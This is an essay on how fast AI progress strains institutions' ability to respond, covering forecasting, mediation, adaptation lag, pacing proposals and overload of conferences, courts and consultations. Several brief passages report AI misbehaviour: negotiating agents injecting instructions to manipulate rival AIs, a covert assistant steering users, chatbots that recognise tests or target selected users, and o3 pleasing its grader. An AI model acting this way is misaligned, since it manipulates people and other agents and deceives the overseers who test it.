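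Cheap forecasts could meaningfully improve response capacity. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so most officials never consult one. But Alexander also describes two weaknesses, both in areas a government would need to know about when dealing with dangerous AI.

AI is worse at predicting the effects of a particular action than at ordinary forecasting. In tests about a year earlier, it did significantly worse on such questions, and the experts Alexander consulted thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. These questions are also easy to misread. An accurate forecaster might predict more AI accidents in 2028 if Congress passes a strict law in 2027. The law might not be the cause, because Congress may be more likely to pass one when AI is already causing trouble. To find out whether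 the law would help, the forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in whether it passes. Researchers are testing this skill in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

Forecasters also keep underestimating AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, during the year, and that AI then solved one. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander says that forecasts of AI progress have been too low every year.

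A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that it is right about rare disasters, because those forecasts take so long to check. Suppose a system gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance when the true chance is 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case the system looks perfectly reliable.

### AI as a mediator

People who agree about the facts may still want different things. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and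 the system chose one by treating the predicted rankings as votes. The members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the experiments do not show that AI mediates better than an experienced diplomat. The system also did not check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believed that an AI model was safe, the system could help them write a well-worded statement that it was.

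A much larger exercise took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents suggested about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's suggestions more than a million times. AI from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise the results. Most of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. This is an encouraging sign that AI can help find agreement that already exists, but agreeing on a list of good ideas is easier than agreeing on who should lose money when a government restricts AI.

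It is less clear whether AI makes opponents more willing to deal with each other. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to the other side, when they believed the message came from AI. But Argyle et al. found that AI messages could moderate people's opinions without consistently making them more willing to treat their opponents fairly.

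AI can also negotiate on people's behalf. In 2025, MIT researchers ran a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Friendly negotiators did better overall, while domineering ones were especially good at getting a larger share for themselves. Some entrants had their negotiators put instructions in messages to manipulate the other side's AI. Governments that let AI negotiate for them would therefore have to protect their AI from manipulation by the other side's.

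### Checking that a rival keeps its word

Agreements about dangerous AI would often fail for lack of checking, even if both sides wanted them. If a developer would gain $10 billion by breaking a promise to pause training without being caught, and lose $40 billion if it was caught, cheating would pay on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below 20%. Inspectors who raised that chance from 10% to 30% would make the promise believable, even if the developer were no more honest than before.

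An AI inspector could help by reading a company's confidential records, reporting only whether the company had kept its promise, and then being deleted. Companies would never give a rival's employees that kind of access. But both sides would have to trust the inspector and be sure that the records were complete. If one company supplied the inspector, the other would have good reason to refuse it.

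Lizka would prefer AI to improve people's understanding before it transforms much else. A participant in the discussion of one of Lizka's posts noted that checking a proposal is often easier than writing one. For example, anyone could ask an AI whether a draft treaty concentrates power. This favours defenders as long as proposals are public and people know what to look for, but someone can remove that advantage by hiding the important part of a plan. Better negotiation could also help two parties collude against everyone else, unless the victims anticipate it and organise in time.

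### Who has the tools and who can trust them

Much depends on who gets the best tools first. Another participant in that discussion feared that an authoritarian government could use superior forecasts and strategic advice to make its power permanent, perhaps without the public learning that the technology existed. Wide access would reduce this danger and could let small charities compete with richer opponents. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone used the same model, its developer could decide which positions it argues for. This is a particular problem for decisions about AI, because voters and officials may consult models made by the companies they are thinking of restricting.

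Users also need to be able to tell which tools are reliable. Forecasting systems have a measurable record, at least on common events, but people in Hackenburg's experiments could not tell an accurate persuader from an inaccurate one. Independent testers could do some of this checking for them. A chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so testers can regularly ask it the same questions and check whether its answers change, as Velez and colleagues suggest. They might miss a chatbot that tries to persuade only selected users, or one that recognises the test.

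Defenders also have to adopt AI about as quickly as manipulators do. At five minutes per claim, a person would take about three hours to check the 37 claims in one of the AI's conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg's team used an automated system that picked out the claims and searched the web for evidence. A newspaper or an electoral commission could do the same but would first have to satisfy its lawyers and editors, while a fraudster can start immediately.

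Accurate information also doesn't help people who never see it. The covert assistant had trouble raising UBI without annoying its users, and an honest assistant that tried to warn people about dangerous AI would have the same trouble. The conversations that corrected false beliefs were with people who had agreed to explain what they thought.

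## How faster change shortens the time to respond

Even when people know about a danger and agree on a remedy, the remedy may take a year or two to work. Adaptation lag is the time between when a new AI capability appears and when adequate safeguards are in place. A lag of eighteen months does little harm if AI barely changes in that time, but if AI changes a great deal, the safeguards may protect people only from systems that developers have already replaced.

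*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how both governments and developers could fall behind AI progress. Governments may not know what a developer's internal models can do. When the paper appeared, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before public release. Developers may be unable to test new safety methods as fast as their models change. The paper estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so it recommends that developers start before AI automates most of their research.

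### Research time and calendar time

Measuring progress by the calendar or by the amount of research done gives the same result at a steady pace, but not when research speeds up. If METR is right that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, a calendar year there now contains about two years of progress at the old pace, while a legislature still has only one year of sittings in which to respond.

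METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured increase at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

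Work by Anthropic's researchers may have sped up much more than progress in its models. Cotra reasons that capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. To double the overall rate of progress, they would have to improve algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. But testing ideas also takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

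Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. On these rough numbers, during one month of a parliamentary inquiry, researchers could do ten months of work and capabilities could advance as much as they would have in two months at the old pace.

Few studies so far have directly measured the effect on researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot on one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

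### What AI speeds up and what it doesn't

AI can also speed up parts of a response. It can analyse ten thousand incident reports overnight, draft a bill and list the laws it conflicts with, or write software that monitors a developer's models.

Other parts of a response take time for reasons that have little to do with how fast anyone thinks. Elections happen on fixed dates. Courts must give both sides time to prepare and appeal. An inspector earns trust by being right over many inspections. A trial that looks for harm two years after treatment takes at least two years.

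Treaties can take years to come into force even after negotiators have finished the text. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 but took effect only in April 1997, because 65 countries had to ratify it first. Using AI to draft the text faster would not have shortened that wait.

Some steps are slow by choice. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He argues that AI simulations could replace some animal tests and make it easier to choose doses. That is plausible, but regulators would first need enough real trials to know when to trust the simulations. He also accepts that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers.

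A few slow steps can cancel most of the benefit of speeding up the rest. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months, of which 4 are spent on analysis, drafting and programming and 14 on consultation, votes and a court challenge. If AI does the analysis, drafting and programming ten times as fast, the total falls to 14.4 months, and even if AI did that work instantly, the safeguard would still take 14 months.

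### How far capability grows in the meantime

If capability doubles every *d* months and a safeguard takes *L* months, then by the time the safeguard works, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so *L* = 18. In that time, capability grows fourfold if it doubles every nine months, and about 23-fold if it doubles every four. If faster drafting cuts the delay to 14.4 months, capability still grows 12-fold at the faster pace. To limit that growth to fourfold, the safeguard would have to be ready in eight months.

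The formula assumes a steady pace. If the doubling time drops from nine months to four and a half midway through an eighteen-month period, capability grows twofold in the first nine months and fourfold in the next nine. The total is eightfold, compared with fourfold at a steady pace.

"Capability" here could mean computing power, the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, or a score on some set of tests, and these grow at different rates. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the number of hours a human expert would need for software tasks that a model completes about half the time. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

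Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) covers the AI chips sold each quarter. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. That growth implies a doubling every five and a half months, a pace Epoch AI expects to slow.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
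|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 4 times |
| METR's time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 6 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | about 5.5 months | 10 times |
| METR's time horizon, faster estimate | 4 months | 23 times |

The time horizon has become hard to measure. Cotra reports that METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress even at the faster pace. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according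 to Newsroom America.

Tests can also overstate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

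Doubling any of these measures doesn't double the danger. If an attack on a power grid takes a month of skilled work, a model that goes from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may be no more dangerous. A later doubling, from two weeks to four, could make the attack possible. Defenders get better models too. But an increase by a factor of 23 still means that people have to design the safeguard for systems very unlike any they have studied.

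These uncertainties greatly affect when dangerous AI arrives. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can fully replace a developer's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A safeguard that takes 18 months and was begun in December 2026 would be ready in June 2028, which would be too late. However, a variant of the group's model in ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) assumes that AI improves slowly at judging whether a promising result has any real value. That one change moves the date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, eight months after the safeguard would be ready.

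### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, asks readers to imagine that every discovery, invention and political event from 1925 to 2025 had instead happened in the ten years after 1925.

If events from the start of 1925 had happened ten times as fast, scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in the spring of 1926, and an atomic bomb would have destroyed Hiroshima about eight months later. The Second World War would have lasted seven months, and astronauts would have landed on the Moon in the middle of 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who advised the president during the real crisis, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much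 riskier course.

The authors think such a decade is quite likely once AI can do research. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while AI labour can grow many times over in a year because developers keep adding chips and making models more efficient. The thought experiment understates the difficulty in one respect, because it speeds up politics along with technology. A real legislature would have to respond to a century of inventions in ten years while working at its usual speed.

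MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting for AI to solve the resulting problems might not work, because some decisions have to be made before AI can help with them. For example, if one country used an early lead to seize lasting control over the others, better AI would arrive too late to advise against it.

But slow steps delay technology as well as politics. Engineers would still have to build and test rockets, and doctors would have to wait for patients to recover. If those steps can't go ten times as fast, much of the century's technology won't arrive within the decade, and institutions will have longer to adjust. This is less reassuring for hacking and AI research, which involve few physical steps.

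Cotra (2026) concludes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that anyone who expects a fast takeoff should think it worthwhile to slow AI down if that would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

### The interval before a capability spreads

For some dangers, the time to respond is the interval between a capability's first appearance and the day almost anyone can use it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first model with a new ability usually comes from one of a few rich developers, which can restrict who uses it. Reaching the same ability then gets cheaper every year, so Toner doubts governments can keep it scarce for long without very intrusive controls.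 She wants them to use the interval to prepare.

Hospitals, for example, could use a new model to fix security flaws in their software while the model's developer still controls who has access. Once criminals can download an equally good model, every hospital that hasn't finished is exposed to attack.

The length of the buffer depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One reader of that post thought the gap was widening because American companies had made it harder for Chinese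 ones to train on their models' outputs. Even a 12-month lead would be too short for a safeguard that takes 18 months.

Governments may not get the whole interval because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, their time to respond starts only when the developer tells them what its model can do. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before disclosing it, and an equally good open-weight model appears eight months after the original, governments have four months to respond. If somebody steals the model in the first week, governments have almost no time.

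Faster progress could shorten the buffer further. If open-weight developers always stay two doublings behind, they are eighteen months behind when capability doubles every nine months, but only eight months behind when it doubles every four. The buffer helps only against dangers that require many people to have the technology, so it gives no protection from an AI that is already dangerous in the laboratory where it first runs.

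### Why a six-week delay may be worth three days

Developers can also gain time by slowing down. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

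The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

The numbers differ because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. During the six weeks, its researchers keep looking for better methods with the help of existing models, and the January run can use whatever they find. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6% faster than the old one does, going without it for 42 days sets research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

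Both numbers are useful, for different purposes. The engineers who protect the model's weights get six more weeks before there is anything new to steal, while a legislature trying to pass a law before dangerous AI exists gets two or three days.

A delay is more effective if it applies to the research itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try 14 days. Lifland modelled both waiting periods, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

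| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The waits have more effect than the postponed training run because they recur with every model. Each wait also slows research, which delays later models, so a 60-day wait can postpone superintelligence by more than 60 days. The effect is limited because work continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

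None of this comes close to the time Amodei hoped for. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating, but that researchers can learn a lot about both from current models. Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI reaches the dangerous level within the next six generations of models, the waits add up to twelve weeks at most. Amodei describes them only as a first small step.

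The larger disagreement is about how much time alignment needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research immediately and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and now wants development to stop until alignment and security are much better.

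Many people at AI companies want at least the option of slowing down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. It says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world still lacks the technical and political means to slow down together.

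### Limits that wait for safeguards

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If a safeguard took 18 months instead of 6, AI would stay below the limit for a year longer, whereas a waiting period would end on schedule even if the safeguard weren't ready.

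The proposal depends on finding a good measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better predictions. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that developers already know how to calculate.

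Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he raised serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Developers could then stay within the limit while relying more on the kind of training that made OpenAI's o3 more inclined to please its grader.

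A better measure might solve that problem, but the developers would still have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard and let somebody check their safeguards. They would also need rivals abroad to accept the limits, or enough of a lead to wait even if those rivals refused.

### Institutions that use AI themselves

Optimists can reply that institutions can become faster too. Several governments have started to use AI for the work it speeds up most. In May 2025 the UK government reported that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials did. Later that year the tool sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

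That saves time on work that could otherwise occupy a team for weeks. But people still needed time to write their responses, and ministers still had to decide what to do about them. Lobbyists can also use AI to send many more responses, which adds to backlogs.

Saving time on individual tasks also doesn't always make an organisation faster. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave staff Microsoft's AI assistant for three months in late 2024. Many liked it and said it saved time, but the department's evaluation found no robust evidence that they had become more productive.

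The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to help write and revise its laws. In 2025, its government predicted that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The country's federal assembly has mainly advisory powers, so the government has fewer votes to wait for. A democracy could match that speed only by giving up some of the debate and scrutiny that slow its lawmaking.

A safer way for democracies to act quickly is to take the slow steps early. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly during AI development, and continuous tests of developers' internal models to know when to use those powers. Parliament could spend two years debating such a power, and courts could settle its limits, before anyone needed it. When a dangerous model appeared, AI could help officials go through the test results in an afternoon, and the law would already allow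 them to act that evening.

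## How weaker AI can overload and destabilise institutions

The power to stop a dangerous model on the same evening as an alarming test result is of little use if the official who receives the result has thousands of other items to read first, or is busy with a banking crisis. Weaker AI could cause either problem. It makes applications, complaints and reports easy to write, which can overload the people who still have to check them. It could also cause shocks, such as mass unemployment or cyberattacks, that use up the attention, money and trust a government needs to prepare for dangerous AI.

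### How a queue becomes a backlog

Picture an office that can handle 100 cases a week. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and staff deal with them in order. If λ cases arrive each week and the office can handle μ, the standard formula for this kind of queue gives an average time from arrival to decision of

1/(μ − λ) weeks

| Cases arriving per week | Average time to a decision |
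|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks, or a quarter of a working day |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks, or one working day |
| 99 | 1 week |
| 110 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 10 cases a week |

If an office can handle 100 cases a week, going from 80 new cases a week to 95 makes the average time from a case's arrival to its completion four times as long, although the office is still keeping up. This is because it recovers more slowly from a busy day, with room for only five extra cases a week instead of 20. At 110 new cases a week, it has a backlog of 520 after a year, and a new case waits more than five weeks.

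The office could also avoid the backlog by checking each case less thoroughly. To clear 110 cases a week with the same staff, it has to spend 9% less time on each. It will then make more mistakes, which are harder to notice than a backlog.

AI can speed up checking too. If it doubles both arrivals (from 80 to 160) and the office's capacity (from 100 to 200), the average time falls by half. If it raises capacity only to 150, the office is overwhelmed. Overload therefore depends on whether AI increases submissions more than it increases the capacity to check them.

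Staff can deal with emergencies first even when the queue is long, but only if they can recognise them. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 incident reports a week, of which 10 describe something dangerous. Its filter flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, so staff read about 60 reports to find nine or ten real dangers. If AI raises the total to 10,000 reports and the number of real dangers stays the same, staff have to read about 500 to find the same nine or ten.

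### A conference with twice as many papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where a committee of other researchers selects the papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference on the mathematics of computing, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027, STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC adopted the rules, and in November 2026 its public list showed 1,665 papers.

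Submissions have also risen at other conferences. According to STOC, they rose by 50% at one of the other main theory conferences and by 66% at another. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000.

STOC's committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would read about 50 papers, compared with 24 when there were 800 submissions. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but they belong to the same community that is writing more papers.

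Some of the extra papers are good, which makes the problem harder. STOC's organisers say AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding them. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major theory conferences. An expert can reject a bad paper quickly but needs much more time to check a long proof that may be correct and that its own author can't explain.

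The new rules limit each author to five papers and end anonymous submission, so that authors have to stand behind their work. STOC also posts all submissions publicly, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The year before, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors AI feedback to help them find mistakes before they submitted.

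The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. AI can write a fifth paper as easily as a first, but a person still has to take the time to learn each one well enough to present it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, because watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours.

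STOC treats papers whose authors sent no video by November 16 as withdrawn, so fewer than 1,665 may be under review. It will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027. Until then, there is good evidence that its workload has grown but no evidence about whether its judgement has suffered.

Other conferences have chosen different remedies. ICLR limits established authors to 20 papers each and people who have never published at a major conference in the field to one. This protects reviewers but disadvantages newcomers, since a student new to publishing who has two good papers can submit only one. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announced that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, would replace its ban on AI-written text with a disclosure requirement. FAccT is also adding a layer of senior reviewers.

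These conferences matter for dangerous AI because researchers rely on peer review to judge which safety methods work. An overworked reviewer might let through a flawed paper claiming that some test reliably detects scheming, which could do harm if a developer then relied on the test.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Courts have fewer ways to protect themselves from overload. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) compares them with the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which received five times its usual number of stories in February 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them. A magazine can stop taking submissions or hire more editors, but US federal courts cannot simply refuse to hear cases, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships.

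For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, involved people representing themselves. By the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 16.8%. Shah and Levy ran a sample of 1,600 complaints through an AI detector, which found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff mostly has to write a clear account of what happened, and was essentially absent in patent and securities cases. Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, claims to have proved that AI caused the rise, but the timing and the kinds of case suggest that it did.

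Cohen-Sasson found that cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs rose 55% after ChatGPT's release, from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter. Total civil filings rose by only 2.9%, partly because lawyers filed slightly fewer cases.

Self-represented cases take a court more work, however, because judges have to interpret unclear complaints generously and explain procedure. If such a case takes twice as much work as one with lawyers, Cohen-Sasson's figures imply that the workload rose by about 9%. A court that was at 80% of capacity would now be at 87%, and in the simple queue its cases would take about 50% longer. A court that was at 95% would now have more work than it could handle.

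Shah and Levy found more direct signs of strain. Self-represented cases were not ending faster, and by mid-2025 the filings, orders and other entries they generated in their first six months had risen to more than two and a half times the earlier average. However, Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61% of the complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 54% of similar ones that didn't, and tended to end those cases at an earlier stage. A quick dismissal limits the burden, though somebody still has to read the complaint. Plaintiffs also gain less than one might expect from the number of filings. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that self-represented plaintiffs still very rarely win.

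Courts under strain could still handle an urgent case against an AI developer quickly, because a judge can hear a request for an emergency order within hours, however many other cases are waiting. Delays are more likely in an ordinary lawsuit over an accident. Most such suits go to state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases under simpler rules. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there.

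### Security reports and public comments

Billions of devices use the free program curl to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says that in earlier years more than 15% of the security reports the project received described a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, and many of the others were confident AI-written descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports so that people would have less reason to send bad ones.

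AI had also helped curl. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent the project a long list of possible faults, and dozens of them were real. But accurate reports can overload maintainers too. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) links to a report that Anthropic's Mythos model detected about 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in some 1,000 open-source projects. That is an average of about 23 per project, and many of these projects depend on a few volunteers. Until they fix a real flaw, others with a similar model may find it too.

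Fake comments were a problem for public consultations before chatbots. When the US communications regulator asked for views on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Officials could spot many of them because the wording was identical. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 different comments for a consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments submitted, and readers could not tell them from genuine ones.

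Tools like the British government's Consult can sort tens of thousands of responses by theme, so volume alone needn't overwhelm officials. But sorting responses doesn't show whether a real person holds each view. A regulator that consulted the public on limits to AI development might sort 100,000 comments quickly and still learn very little from them.

### Whether institutions can adapt

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, take a much darker view of AI than the conference organisers. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI erodes expertise, because people hand over tasks that would have maintained their skills. They also argue that it takes over decisions people should reflect on and debate, and isolates people who would otherwise have worked together. They think these effects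 follow from using AI as designed, so better management would not remove them.

STOC's experience supports Hartzog and Silbey's argument about expertise. Its organisers fear that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers, which is very close to what Hartzog and Silbey predict. But STOC changed its rules within months. Hartzog and Silbey regard the ability to adapt as the main strength of institutions, and in this case AI prompted STOC to adapt.

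The court data give even less support to the idea that AI drives out experts. If people were replacing lawyers with chatbots, filings by lawyers should have fallen where self-represented filings rose. But Cohen-Sasson found that both rose in civil rights cases. In the other category that Cohen-Sasson studied closely, lawyers' filings started falling before ChatGPT appeared.

Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract of a reply by Andrew Perlman, who asks what baseline Hartzog and Silbey use to judge institutions that use AI. Their baseline seems to be courts and universities as they ought to work. But real courts were already too expensive for many people, and a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that public trust in institutions had been falling for years. Perlman expects AI to worsen some of these weaknesses and relieve others.

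Perlman's question is also worth asking about the evidence on overload. But an institution that was already weak before AI may have little spare capacity, so even a small extra burden could matter a great deal.

### Jobs, cyberattacks and attention

Mass unemployment would probably change politics more than any other shock AI might cause, but it had not happened by late 2026. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment 319,000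 jobs above trend.

AI may already be making it harder for young people to find work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that French firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in total headcount. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), so AI may not be the main cause there.

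This harms the people concerned, but it is far smaller than the disruption Leicht feared would make sensible AI policy unlikely. It is also weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do most office work, since the systems in these studies could not.

Cyberattacks could cause a shock much faster. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to as much as 50°C, which spoiled food and started fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in one day. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. Landymore also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that AI-enabled attacks had risen by almost 90% in a year.

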